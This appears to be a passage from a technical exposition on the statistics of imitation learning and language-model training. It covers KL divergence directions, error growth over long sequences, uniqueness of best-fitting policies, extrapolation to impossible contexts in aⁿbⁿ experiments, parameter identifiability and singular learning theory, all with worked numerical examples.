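| Task | Accuracy with forward KL | Accuracy with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news facts that the model didn't know | 38.0% | 11.0% |
| Using software tools | 66.3% | 55.7% |

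The gap was largest on the news facts. On tool use, the model already scored 34.0% before training, and both directions improved on that.

A likely reason is that reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token 90%, the student gives it 0.1%, and all other tokens count as one alternative. The derivative of the forward divergence with respect to the correct token's logit is q − p, or −0.899. The derivative of the reverse divergence is

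q × [ln(q/p) − KL(student ‖ teacher)] = 0.001 × (−6.80 − 2.29) = −0.009

Forward KL therefore pushes the correct token up about 100 times as hard as reverse KL does. Reverse KL works better when the student already gives the right answer a reasonable probability and mainly needs to drop wrong ones. The experiment may exaggerate the difference, though, because the researchers kept the settings from their main experiments, which used forward KL.

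Developers can't simply make the same switch with human demonstrations. But these comparisons show that the best direction of the KL divergence depends on what the student has already learned, and that covering everything the teacher does isn't always a mistake.

### Rare actions can decide the fit

Forward KL can make the best-fitting policy depend on events that almost never happen. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2023) gives an example with only two policies in the class, one that never takes an action and one that takes it half of the time. If people take the action once in a million times, the KL projection is the policy that takes it half of the time, even though the other seems the obvious choice. The policy that never takes the action has infinite divergence because it gives zero probability to something people do.

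Squared Hellinger distance leads to the opposite choice. "Never" is 0.000001 from the human policy, and "half of the time" is 0.58 from it.

The theorem is correct about the limit, but it doesn't describe what happens with a record of ordinary size. In 1,000 recorded choices, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody takes the rare action, in which case maximum likelihood selects "never". Once the action appears, it selects "half of the time", however long the record is.

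The instability can also arise without probabilities of zero. Park and colleagues also fit a bell curve of fixed width to data with rare, distant outliers. In the steering example, suppose a faulty sensor records a position of 10,000 in one of every 10,000 recordings. That moves the mean, and so the centre of the maximum-likelihood curve, by about 1. The Hellinger projection barely moves, because the outliers' small share of the data limits their effect on the Hellinger distance. Park and colleagues conclude that a projection under a more stable measure is often a better target for estimation.

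### How the error grows with length

Rare events matter more in long sequences, because log loss adds up over every action. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how much this can cost. They compare the distributions over whole sequences of H actions by squared Hellinger distance, and look for guarantees of the form

distance(human, imitator) ≤ C × OPT + ε

OPT is the smallest distance that any policy in the class achieves, and ε is an error that shrinks as the record grows. Even with unlimited data, the imitator's distance can be as large as C times OPT. If the class contains the human policy, OPT is zero, so C doesn't matter.

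For misspecified classes, they find the following:

| Method | Factor C, up to constants | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-estimator | Independent of H | None |
| Log loss | H × ln W / δ | The human probability of an action is never more than W times the model's |
| Log loss with a cross-validation step | H × ln W | The same |
| Any method that fits one position at a time | At least H in the worst case | The positions share no parameters |

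In the second row, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Without a limit on W, log loss has no finite factor, as the example of the rare action suggests. Cross-validation removes δ by training separate policies on different parts of the record and then choosing between them with the ρ-estimator.

The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed, compares each policy with every rival in the class. If r is the rival's probability for a recorded sequence divided by the policy's own, the sequence counts against the policy by

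(√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

This score always lies between −1 and 1, so one sequence has only a limited effect on the comparison, however improbable the policy makes it. Replacing the score with ln r gives maximum likelihood again and removes the limit. The ρ-estimator compares each policy with the others and selects the one whose worst result is best. The method proves that the data contain enough information to avoid error growth, but searching over pairs of policies is impractical for a large model.

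The guarantee for log loss is weak at realistic lengths. If a model gives every token a probability of at least 1 in 100,000, W is at most 100,000 and ln W is about 11.5, so H × ln W is about 11,500 for 1,000 tokens. Since the distance can't exceed 2, the bound is informative only if OPT is below roughly 0.0002, ignoring the constants. The weakness comes partly from log loss itself, not just from the proof. Rohatgi and colleagues construct well-behaved classes in which the likelihood optimum's error is of order H × OPT, until it reaches a constant.

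The last row of the table covers every loss that is a sum over positions, when each position has its own parameters. It applies even to a learner that knows the human policy exactly, because the choice that looks best at one position may rule out a good match later. But in the example that proves the result, OPT is only 2⁻ᴴ. For 100 tokens, OPT is about 10⁻³⁰, so an error 100 times larger would still be negligible. The result rules out a general guarantee better than order H for these methods, but it doesn't show that they do much worse than the best policy in the class in practice.

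### A rare context that outweighs the common one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which the loss is large enough to matter. Each sequence has H tokens, and every token is 0 or 1. In a common context, people choose each token by a fair coin flip. In a rare context, which has a probability of 1/H, every token is 1. The model has one parameter θ, between 0 and 1, which both contexts share:

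- In the common context, the probability of a 1 is σ(θ/√H).
- In the rare context, the probability of a 1 is σ(θ).

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Setting θ to 0 matches the human exactly in the common context but makes every token in the rare context a 50/50 choice. Raising θ improves the match in the rare context but slightly biases the policy in the common one.

The rare context occurs once in H sequences but has H tokens, so it adds about one token's worth of loss on average. The slope of the expected log loss is therefore approximately

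θ/4 + σ(θ) − 1

The common context contributes θ/4 to the slope of the loss, which favours a smaller θ, and the rare context contributes σ(θ) − 1, which favours a larger one. The total slope rises from −0.5 at θ = 0 to 0.25 − 0.269 = −0.019 at θ = 1. The loss therefore falls across the whole allowed range, and maximum likelihood selects θ = 1. The upper limit on θ makes little difference, because the optimum without it would be about 1.04.

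For H = 10,000, the two settings compare as follows:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 (likelihood optimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1, common context | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Probability of a 1, rare context | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Sequence-level KL divergence (nats) | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0002 | 0.0617 |

We can check the last row by hand. At θ = 0 the model is wrong only in the rare context, which has probability 0.0001. The distance within any context is at most 2, so the total is at most 0.0002. At θ = 1, the human and model probabilities for one token in the common context have an overlap, Σₐ √(p(a)q(a)), of about 1 − 0.000003125. Over 10,000 independent tokens the overlap falls to e^(−0.03125) = 0.9692, so the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.9692) = 0.0615. The rare context adds 0.0002.

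The likelihood optimum is thus about 300 times as far from the human policy as another member of the class, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Within each context, every token here is independent of the ones before it, so the gap does not come from compounding error, in which an imitator's early mistakes lead it into unfamiliar contexts.

In the common context, the bias raises the expected number of 1s from 5,000 to 5,025. The standard deviation is 50, so the shift is hard to detect in any one sequence, but it affects 9,999 sequences in 10,000. In return, the probability of the all-ones sequence in the rare context rises from about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ to about 10⁻¹³⁶⁰. In practice, the model will never produce that sequence with either setting. The increase still reduces log loss substantially, but it barely changes squared Hellinger distance.

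Whether maximum likelihood chooses the wrong policy depends on what the imitator is for. If only an exact match in the rare context has any value, θ = 0 is clearly better. If each correct token has some value, θ = 1 has an advantage, because it gets 73% of the rare context's tokens right instead of 50%. Jiang and colleagues use Hellinger distance because it limits how much the probability of any event can differ between people and the imitator.

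### The square-root result

Rohatgi and colleagues had asked whether a fast algorithm could reduce the factor from order H to a smaller power of H. Jiang and colleagues prove that it can, for a simplified type of language model. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and achieves a factor of order

min(d, √H)

where d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 tokens, √H is 100. In the example with the rare context, d is 1, and the algorithm's error is of order 1/H plus a statistical error that shrinks with more data.

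The algorithm gives less weight to the few sequences that would move the parameters most, such as those from the rare context. This weighting also discards some of the information that guides the optimiser towards a good fit, so the algorithm adds back a small share, τ, of the ordinary likelihood gradient. If a fraction α of the data are sequences that a good policy can't explain, the error has a term of order α/τ, which shrinks as τ increases, and a term of order τHα, which grows. The two are equal at τ = 1/√H, where each is √H × α. When d is smaller than √H, the algorithm instead fits the likelihood on many combinations of blocks of data, some of which contain no exceptional sequences. In both cases it chooses among the resulting policies using bounded pairwise comparisons like those of the ρ-estimator.

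The guarantee assumes that:

- each token has only two possible values;
- the logits are linear in the parameters, with features that are fixed in advance;
- the parameters and features are bounded, which keeps the logits between −2 and 2;
- the training sequences are independent.

A matching lower bound rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that always returns a policy from the class and does better than order √H for every d. The bound assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

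Transformers satisfy few of these assumptions, since they learn their features and choose among many thousands of tokens. But they do share parameters across contexts, and in the example this sharing lets a rare context affect a common one. Neither paper measures how much a trained language model loses this way. A larger class can remove the problem. Every efficient learner restricted to the original class fails on the hard cases used to prove the lower bound, but a policy outside that class could match people exactly by reading a single plus or minus sign in the context.

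## Is the best-fitting policy unique?

If the model class contains the human policy, all policies with the smallest expected KL divergence are identical in the contexts that people meet. If the class is only known to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, policies that tie for the smallest divergence can differ in those contexts only in how they treat actions that people never take. Other classes can have tied optima that act very differently. The divergence doesn't constrain the policy in contexts that people never meet, so the imitator's behaviour there depends on the model class and the training method.

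### Classes that contain the human policy

If the class contains the human policy, the minimum divergence is zero. By Gibbs' inequality, every optimum then matches the human policy in almost every context people encounter, so any two optima also match each other there.

If the class contains the human policy, that policy is the only optimum, whatever other policies the class contains. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time, and the class contains just three policies, which choose A 70%, 69% and 10% of the time. The 70% policy is the only optimum.

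### Convex classes

The average of two policies q and r is the policy

m(a | x) = ½ q(a | x) + ½ r(a | x)

One convex class is the set of all weighted averages of ten fixed policies. Another is the set of all policies whose probability of braking never falls as the number of hazards in view rises, because averaging two such policies gives another policy with the same property.

To prove uniqueness, suppose that q and r are both best-fitting policies, with the same finite divergence D*. Because −ln is strictly convex, −ln m is at most the average of −ln q and −ln r, with equality only where q and r are equal. Averaging over human contexts and actions gives

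D(m) = ½ D(q) + ½ D(r) − G = D* − G

where G = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ p(a | x) ln [m(a | x) / √(q(a | x) r(a | x))]

If q and r give different probabilities to any action that people take in a context they meet, then G is positive and the average m has a smaller divergence than D*. Since the class is convex, it contains m, so q and r are not best-fitting policies.

Patilea (2001) gives this uniqueness result in *Convex Models, MLE and Misspecification* for convex classes that may not contain the true distribution. Patilea also points out that the parameters may still not be unique, which the next section discusses.

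The proof covers only actions that people take. Suppose people choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, but every policy in the class must give at least 10% in total to two other actions, C and D. This class is convex, but it has more than one best-fitting policy. Each gives A 63% and B 27%, and any split of the remaining 10% between C and D gives the same divergence, −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats. If the class contains the human policy, the best fit is unique, because it matches that policy exactly and leaves no probability for actions that nobody takes.

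In a convex class, policies that nearly tie for the best fit must also be similar on the human data. If q and r are both within 0.001 nats of the minimum, G can't exceed 0.001, because otherwise the average of q and r would fall below the minimum. Their probabilities for the actions that people take then differ by at most about 9% (root mean square over the human data). *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) uses G in this way, as the square of a distance between two candidates.

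They also restate a theorem by Li for convex classes that have no best member. If the infimum of the divergence over the class is finite, every sequence of policies whose divergences approach it converges to the same limit on the actions that people take, even if that limit lies outside the class. For example, if people always choose A, a softmax model's divergence approaches zero only as its probability of A approaches 1, which no finite logits reach.

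Lardy and colleagues extend the theorem to some cases in which every policy in the class has infinite divergence. They compare two policies by the average difference between their log losses, which can be finite even when both average losses are infinite. In one example, the true distribution has much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the class contains all mixtures of two normal distributions centred on −1 and +1. The even mixture is the unique best fit, although every mixture has infinite divergence from the true distribution.

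### Exponential families

A policy class can have a unique optimum without being convex. The braking model from the previous section sets the log-odds of braking to θz, where z is the number of hazards. At θ = 0 it brakes 50% of the time with either one hazard or two, and at θ = 2 it brakes 88% of the time with one and 98% with two. Averaging these two policies gives braking rates of 69% and 74%. No θ produces both rates, because the θ that gives 69% for one hazard gives 83% for two.

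The optimum is still unique, because the model is an exponential family. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that if some member q* of such a family has the same average features as the true distribution, then every other member q satisfies

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ q*) + KL(q* ‖ q)

The same identity holds for policies if we average all three terms over human contexts. The last term is positive unless q and q* are the same policy in those contexts, so q* is the only optimum. In the braking example, the best fit has θ ≈ 1.195. For θ = 1, the identity gives 0.00735 = 0.00231 + 0.00504 nats.

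This applies to a language model's output layer if the rest of the network is fixed, but not to the whole network, which also learns its own features.

### Ties in classes that are not convex

Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and the class contains only the policies 20/80 and 80/20. Both have a divergence of

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223 nats

Their average is 50/50, which would match people exactly, but it isn't in the class.

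A slight change in the data breaks the tie. If people chose A 51% of the time, 80/20 would be the only best fit, and if they chose it 49% of the time, 20/80 would be. A two-percentage-point change in human behaviour can therefore change the imitator's by 60 points.

When two policies tie exactly, one usually has a much higher likelihood than the other on a finite record, purely by chance. Each A in the record multiplies the likelihood of 80/20 relative to 20/80 by four, and each B divides it by four. In a record of 10,000 choices, there is a 96% chance that one policy's likelihood is at least 4,096 times the other's, although neither is closer to the human policy.

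Ties can also occur in a softmax model. An earlier section described three equally common contexts in which people choose one token 50% of the time and the other two 25% each, with a different favourite in each context. A model of width 1 can't match this. One of its best policies is:

| Context | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (people favour A) | 46.6% | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| Second (people favour B) | 21.6% | 46.6% | 31.8% |
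| Third (people favour C) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

This policy roughly fits two contexts and fits the third poorly. Two other policies fit the first or the second context poorly instead, and all three have an expected divergence of 0.027 nats. Averaging the three would reduce it to 0.012 nats, but a model of width 1 can't represent the average. If one context became slightly rarer, the best policy would be the one that fits that context poorly.

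Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form a convex class. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that the functions a given architecture can compute form a convex set only if its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit, is a polynomial. The commonly used activation functions are not polynomials. For many of them, the set stays non-convex even after adding every function within some fixed distance of it. The theorem is about a network's raw outputs, so it doesn't directly cover the probabilities that a softmax computes from them, but the width-1 example shows that a class of softmax policies can also be non-convex.

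A class that isn't convex can have ties, but doesn't have to. The exact ties above depend on symmetries in human behaviour that real text is unlikely to have. Near-ties are more plausible, and on a finite record they have much the same effect. If people choose A 51% of the time, the policy that chooses A 20% of the time still fits better than the one that chooses it 80% of the time in about a quarter of records of 1,000 choices. Ties also matter less in a class that comes close to the human policy, because the tied policies are then both close to the human policy and so to each other.

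### Contexts that never occur

All these results concern contexts that people meet. A context that never occurs adds nothing to the expected divergence, whatever the imitator does there. The human policy isn't defined in such a context, because nobody has ever acted in it. So even when the class contains the human policy, the optimal policies in the class can differ arbitrarily outside the human data.

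How much the best-fitting policies differ depends on how flexible the policy class is. The braking model has only one parameter, so fitting it to contexts with one or two hazards also fixes its braking probability with three, at 97%. That figure relies on the assumption that each hazard adds the same amount to the log-odds, not on observations of drivers facing three hazards. If the model had a separate parameter for three hazards, every braking probability there would fit the data equally well.

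### The aⁿbⁿ experiment

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave a clear early demonstration with small transformers. They trained the models on an artificial language called aⁿbⁿ, in which every string is a run of as followed by the same number of bs, such as ab or aaabbb. The language combines two rules:

- The numbers of as and bs are equal.
- No a comes after a b.

The researchers then gave the models eight-letter prompts that can't begin any string in the language. Of the 256 possible prompts, 251 are of this kind, and they have a probability of zero in the training distribution. A model can still complete such a prompt so that the numbers of as and bs are equal, and the researchers measured how often the models did so. For example, adding bb to the shorter prompt abaa gives three of each letter.

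Some models were trained by maximum likelihood alone. Two other variants added a second loss on impossible prompts, which rewarded unequal numbers of a's and b's in one variant and equal numbers in the other.

| Training | Validation loss on aⁿbⁿ | Average share of impossible prompts completed with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34% to 63% |
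| Also trained towards unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Also trained towards equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% | 63% to 100% |

The validation losses are only approximately equal, but the differences are too small to explain the results. The first two variants' losses differ by 0.0008, which is less than either variant's standard deviation across runs, yet one variant equalised the numbers 43.7% of the time and the other never did.

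The 43.7% is an average over 20 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Equalising the numbers in impossible strings did not raise the likelihood for these models. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the result to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

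### Evidence since then

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, tested whether architecture makes a difference. They trained five kinds of model on six artificial languages, with five seeds each. The table shows the results on aⁿbⁿ for every architecture except a simple linear model, which couldn't learn the language. LSTM and xLSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a memory. Mamba works in a similar way.

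| Architecture | Test loss | Equal numbers, possible prompts | Equal numbers, impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 100% | 66% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 44% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 100% | 38% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 100% | 30% |

A model that chose every token at random would score 15% on the impossible prompts. The transformer did best on these prompts, although it had the highest loss of the four models. The ranking of the other three is uncertain, because results varied widely between seeds, and Mészáros and colleagues report the largest accuracies, so typical ones may be lower.

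No architecture was best on every language. In one language, each string is a run of b's followed by an even number of a's. On impossible prompts, the LSTM kept the number of a's even 100% of the time and the transformer only 7% of the time, though their test losses were 0.037 and 0.039 respectively. But the transformer kept the number even only 16% of the time on possible prompts, so it hadn't properly learned the language. The result shows that models with similar losses can behave very differently, but it provides little evidence about impossible contexts in particular.

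*Facts in Stats* (2025) found that when the training data had little variety, training produced models that minimised the loss on the training distribution but failed outside it, while more varied data produced models that also did well outside it. The paper gives two possible explanations and leaves open which is correct. More variety may change the set of optima, so that solutions that fail outside the training distribution no longer minimise the training loss. Or both kinds of solution may remain optimal, and more variety only makes the ones that generalise easier for the optimiser to find.

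### Full support restores uniqueness in principle

If every possible context has a probability above zero, the human distribution has full support. The human policy is then defined everywhere, and a model with zero divergence must match it everywhere. Reizinger and colleagues note that this makes the optimum unique. Even with full support, several models could tie for the best fit if the model class is not convex and doesn't contain the human policy.

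The extra loss in the aⁿbⁿ experiment had an effect similar to that of widening the support. It gave weight to impossible prompts, and the models moved towards whichever completions it rewarded.

A unique optimum isn't necessarily a desirable one. Suppose we mixed 1% of random strings into the aⁿbⁿ data, so that every prompt became possible. Only the random strings could begin with abaa, so the unique best-fitting policy would continue at random after that prompt. To get sensible behaviour in the new contexts, we would need data that includes sensible actions there.

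Human text may well have full support, since someone could type any string. But most strings would be so rare that the model could handle them badly while barely increasing its expected divergence. A later section covers this problem.

### How training breaks the tie

When several policies have the same loss, the optimiser's starting point can decide between them. Suppose that in a set of driving recordings, sirens and flashing lights always occur together. Drivers brake about 95% of the time when both are present and about 5% of the time when neither is. A model sets the log-odds of braking to

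−3 + θ₁ × (lights) + θ₂ × (siren)

where each variable is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if not. Every setting with θ₁ + θ₂ = 6 matches the drivers exactly. Because the two signals always occur together, gradient descent changes θ₁ and θ₂ by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes.

| Starting point (θ₁, θ₂) | End point | Brakes for lights alone | Brakes for siren alone |
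|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 50% | 50% |
| (4, −4) | (7, −1) | 98% | 2% |

Both models have a divergence of zero. More recordings of the same kind would never distinguish them, but a recording of drivers who saw lights without a siren would.

Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some of the tied optima more often than others. In Bayesian inference, the odds between two explanations after seeing the data are their prior odds times the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. If both explanations assign the same probability to every string that can occur, this ratio is always 1, so prior odds of four to one remain four to one even with unlimited data.

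Mészáros and colleagues propose a prior that favours simple explanations. It gives each explanation a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces its predictions. An explanation whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. No computer can calculate K in general, so the prior is an ideal for comparison, not a training method.

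Their transformer did show some bias toward simplicity while learning aⁿbⁿ. It first learned to put a's before b's, which they argue is the simpler rule, and only later learned to produce equal numbers of each. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the order in which a model learns two rules needn't determine which one it still follows when a prompt breaks the other.

Inductive bias also matters for ordinary contexts missing from a finite record, since the training loss gives them no weight either. Held-out human text contains many such contexts, so developers can use it to measure how well the inductive bias works there. For contexts that people never produce, developers have to construct the tests and decide what the right action would be, because held-out text doesn't include them.

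## When are the best parameters unique?

The best parameters are unique if some setting reaches the smallest expected KL divergence, only one policy has that divergence, and only one setting produces that policy on the contexts that occur. Earlier sections showed how the first two conditions can fail. A softmax model of people who always choose A has no best finite logit, and the policies 20/80 and 80/20 tie when people split evenly. The third condition can fail even when the model matches people exactly. We then know the best policy but can't single out one best setting of the parameters, even with more data. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) write that no method can consistently estimate unidentified parameters.

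### Global and local identifiability

A parameter setting is globally identifiable if no other setting gives the same policy on the contexts that occur. It is locally identifiable if no other nearby setting does.

For example, suppose a model predicts a steering angle with a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centred on θ². If human angles follow such a curve centred on 1, then θ = 1 and θ = −1 both match people exactly, so each is locally but not globally identifiable. If the human curve is centred on 0, then θ = 0 is the only best setting. The best parameter can therefore be unique even if other settings are not globally identifiable.

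### The Fisher information test

The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy. Its entry for parameters i and j is

I_ij(θ) = Σₓ d(x) Σₐ q_θ(a | x) × [∂ ln q_θ(a | x)/∂θᵢ] × [∂ ln q_θ(a | x)/∂θⱼ]

Suppose θ* matches the human policy exactly, and we change the parameters by a small vector Δ. The divergence at θ* is zero, which is its minimum, so its first derivatives there are zero too. Its second derivatives are the entries of I. This is because the second derivative of −ln q is (∂ ln q)² − (∂²q)/q, and the last term averages to zero, since the probabilities always sum to 1. Therefore

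expected KL divergence at θ* + Δ ≈ ½ ΔᵀIΔ

ΔᵀIΔ is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change in the direction Δ. If it is zero, the divergence is flat in that direction to second order.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions, a setting is locally identifiable exactly when I is nonsingular, meaning that no direction has zero information. One condition is that I has constant rank in a neighbourhood of the setting. Pacini (2022), in a paper also titled *Identification in Parametric Models*, shows why this condition matters using the θ² model, whose Fisher information, 4θ², is zero at θ = 0 and positive everywhere else. If the human curve is centred on 0, the divergence is θ⁴/2, which is flat to second order at θ = 0 but still has its unique minimum there. Without the constant-rank condition, a nonsingular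 I still guarantees local identifiability, but a singular I doesn't rule it out.

### When the class doesn't contain the human policy

In a misspecified class, the matrix to check for uniqueness is A, the second derivatives of the expected log loss at the best-fitting setting. If A is positive definite, the loss curves upwards in every direction, so no nearby setting fits equally well. B, the covariance of the derivatives of ln q when people choose the actions, affects how precisely a finite record determines the parameters, through the sandwich formula A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n. Lv and Liu (2010) note in *Model selection principles in misspecified models* that A and B are equal when the model is correct; both are then the Fisher information.

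They can differ a lot when it isn't. In the θ² model, suppose the human curve is centred on −1, which no θ can match. The divergence is

½(θ² + 1)² = ½ + θ² + θ⁴/2

The best setting is θ = 0, where A = 2. The Fisher information there is zero, so using it instead of A would wrongly indicate a flat direction.

A positive definite A shows that the optimum is isolated, but a distant parameter setting might fit equally well. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, therefore work with the pseudo-true set, which contains every parameter setting that minimises the divergence. In one of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and in some conditions the theory predicts that exactly one will enter, but not which one. Their method gives a confidence set that covers each member of the pseudo-true set with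 at least the stated probability in large samples, whether or not the model is correct.

When the pseudo-true set has several members, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the set but may not settle on one member. In the tie between 20/80 and 80/20, the estimate is 80/20 whenever the record has more As than Bs and 20/80 whenever it has fewer. As the record grows, the estimate keeps switching between the two, at longer and longer intervals.

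### The log-linear policy

For one important class, we can answer the question completely. A log-linear policy is what an earlier section called a conditional exponential family, a softmax of the scores θ · T(x, a) with the normalising factor Z_θ(x). The log loss of an action is ln Z_θ(x) − θ · T(x, a). The second term is linear in θ, so only ln Z_θ(x) contributes to the second derivatives, and in any direction Δ

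ΔᵀAΔ = Σₓ d(x) × Var[Δ · T(x, a)]

where the variance is over actions drawn from the model's own policy. The human probabilities don't appear, so here A equals the model's Fisher information even if the class is misspecified.

A variance is never negative, so the expected loss is convex. Because a softmax gives every action positive probability, the variance in a context is zero only if Δ changes the scores of all actions there by the same amount.

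Suppose θ and θ′ are both best settings. A convex function with minima at two points is constant on the segment between them, so its second derivative along that segment is zero. The difference θ′ − θ must therefore shift all actions' scores equally in almost every context. Conversely, any such shift leaves the policy unchanged, because the normalising factor Z cancels it. So if the parameters are unrestricted and a best setting exists, it is unique exactly when no nonzero direction shifts all actions' scores equally in almost every context.

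In the 70/30 example, give each action its own score, s_A and s_B. A policy matches people whenever

s_A − s_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847

The scores (0.847, 0), (0, −0.847) and (10.847, 10) all do this. The Fisher information matrix is

| | s_A | s_B |
|---|---|---|
| s_A | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| s_B | −0.21 | 0.21 |

Raising both scores by the same amount gives ΔᵀIΔ = 0. Raising only s_A by 0.1 gives a predicted divergence of ½ × 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.00105 nats, and the exact value is 0.00104.

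A language model's softmax layer has the same redundancy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how adding the same vector to every token's output weights leaves all probabilities unchanged. If each token's weight vector has 4,096 entries, this gives 4,096 independent flat directions.

### Too little variety in the data

The test depends on the contexts that occur, so a gap in the data can make parameters unidentifiable even if the class has no redundancy. Suppose a model sets the log-odds of braking to α + βz, where z is the number of hazards in view. In every recording z = 2, and drivers brake 90% of the time. The data then determine only

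α + 2β = ln 9 = 2.197

Three settings that match the drivers exactly are:

| α | β | Brakes with two hazards | Brakes with one hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.197 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0 | 1.099 | 90% | 75% |
| −1.803 | 2 | 90% | 55% |

The Fisher information also has a zero direction in a model that puts two weights on the same hazard count, so that only their sum matters. In that model, every setting with the same sum gives the same policy in every possible context, so the choice between them doesn't affect behaviour. With α and β, the choice does affect behaviour as soon as a driver meets one hazard. Zhao and colleagues call changes like those to α and β data-dependent symmetries, because they preserve the model's output only on particular data.

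A little variety in the number of hazards makes the parameters identifiable, but only barely. If 1% of contexts have one hazard and drivers brake in 80% of those, both parameters are unique. Yet lowering the model's braking rate with one hazard from 80% to 60%, while keeping it at 90% with two, would raise the average KL divergence by only about 0.00092 nats. A record of 1,000 choices contains about ten with one hazard, so a typical 95% confidence interval for the braking rate in those contexts would run from about 46% to 95%.

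Weak identification also affects models that researchers use. Cheng and Toda (2026), in *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?*, fitted models of workers' earnings to 70 summary statistics and used them to predict saving. For one model, parameter settings that fitted the statistics about equally well implied average wealth anywhere from 2.2 to 8.2. They prefer to maximise the likelihood of complete earnings histories, which contain more information than the summaries. They still have to assume that the best setting is unique, because the structure of their models doesn't guarantee it.

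### Mixture models and label switching

A mixture model combines several distributions, called components, each with its own share. In the obstacle example, one bell curve can cover the drivers who steer left, to −1, and another those who steer right, to +1. Swapping the two curves' centres, widths and shares changes the parameters but leaves the policy exactly the same. Statisticians call this label switching. With ten different components, there are 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent parameter settings.

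If the components differ and each has a positive share, these settings are normally isolated from each other, so the parameters are locally but not globally identifiable. The choice of labels doesn't affect what the imitator does, but it affects calculations with the parameters. For example, averaging a setting with centres (−1, +1) and one with centres (+1, −1) puts both centres at 0, where the obstacle is.

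The problem is worse when the model has more components than the data need. Suppose all drivers steer right. The best fit can then give one component a share of zero and any centre, or make both components identical and give them any shares. The best settings therefore form continuous sets, and the Fisher information is singular.

A mixture can also be unidentifiable because each person appears only once. With one choice per person, we can't tell whether 70% of people always choose A and the rest never do, or everyone chooses A 70% of the time. With two independent choices per person we could, because 70% of people would choose A twice in the first case and only 49% in the second.

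### A model whose logit is a product

Suppose a policy chooses A over B with log-odds uv, the product of two parameters. If people choose A 70% of the time, every setting with uv = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 is optimal. These settings form the two branches of a hyperbola, and at each of them the likelihood is flat in one direction, along the curve.

If people choose 50/50, the best settings are those with uv = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. Near them the divergence is approximately

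D ≈ (uv)²/8

Everywhere on the two lines except at the origin, there is still only one flat direction. At the origin, every entry of the Fisher information matrix is zero. Moving from there along either line leaves the KL divergence unchanged, while moving diagonally to u = v = t raises it by t⁴/8. The matrix doesn't show this difference because it contains only second derivatives.

Educational testing uses a model of this form. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) studies tests in which the log-odds of a correct answer are a × (ability − difficulty), where a measures how sharply a question separates strong and weak respondents. With one question and one respondent whose ability is fixed at zero, the log-odds are −a × difficulty, which is the uv model apart from the minus sign.

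### Watanabe's theory of singular models

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a problem regular if exactly one parameter setting is best and A is positive definite there, and singular otherwise. Neural networks and mixtures are generally singular. Watanabe's theory describes how such models learn when they make Bayesian predictions, which average the policies of all parameter settings, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood.

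The key quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which describes how much of the parameter space comes close to the optimum. In a regular model with k parameters, the settings with a divergence below ε fill a small ellipsoid. Its width is proportional to √ε in each direction, so its volume is proportional to ε^(k/2). In general the volume is approximately proportional to

ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A regular model has λ = k/2 and m = 1. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, therefore interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

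We can calculate λ for the uv model when people choose 50/50. Let u and v range from −1 to 1. The share of that square where |uv| is below s is s × (1 + ln(1/s)). A divergence of ε corresponds to s = √(8ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. At s = 0.01, 5.6% of the square is this close to the optimum. If the divergence were (u² + v²)/8, as in a regular model with two parameters, the share would be only 0.008%. Suzuki and colleagues prove that their model has the same λ and m when people choose 50/50. When people don't, λ is still ½ but m is 1.

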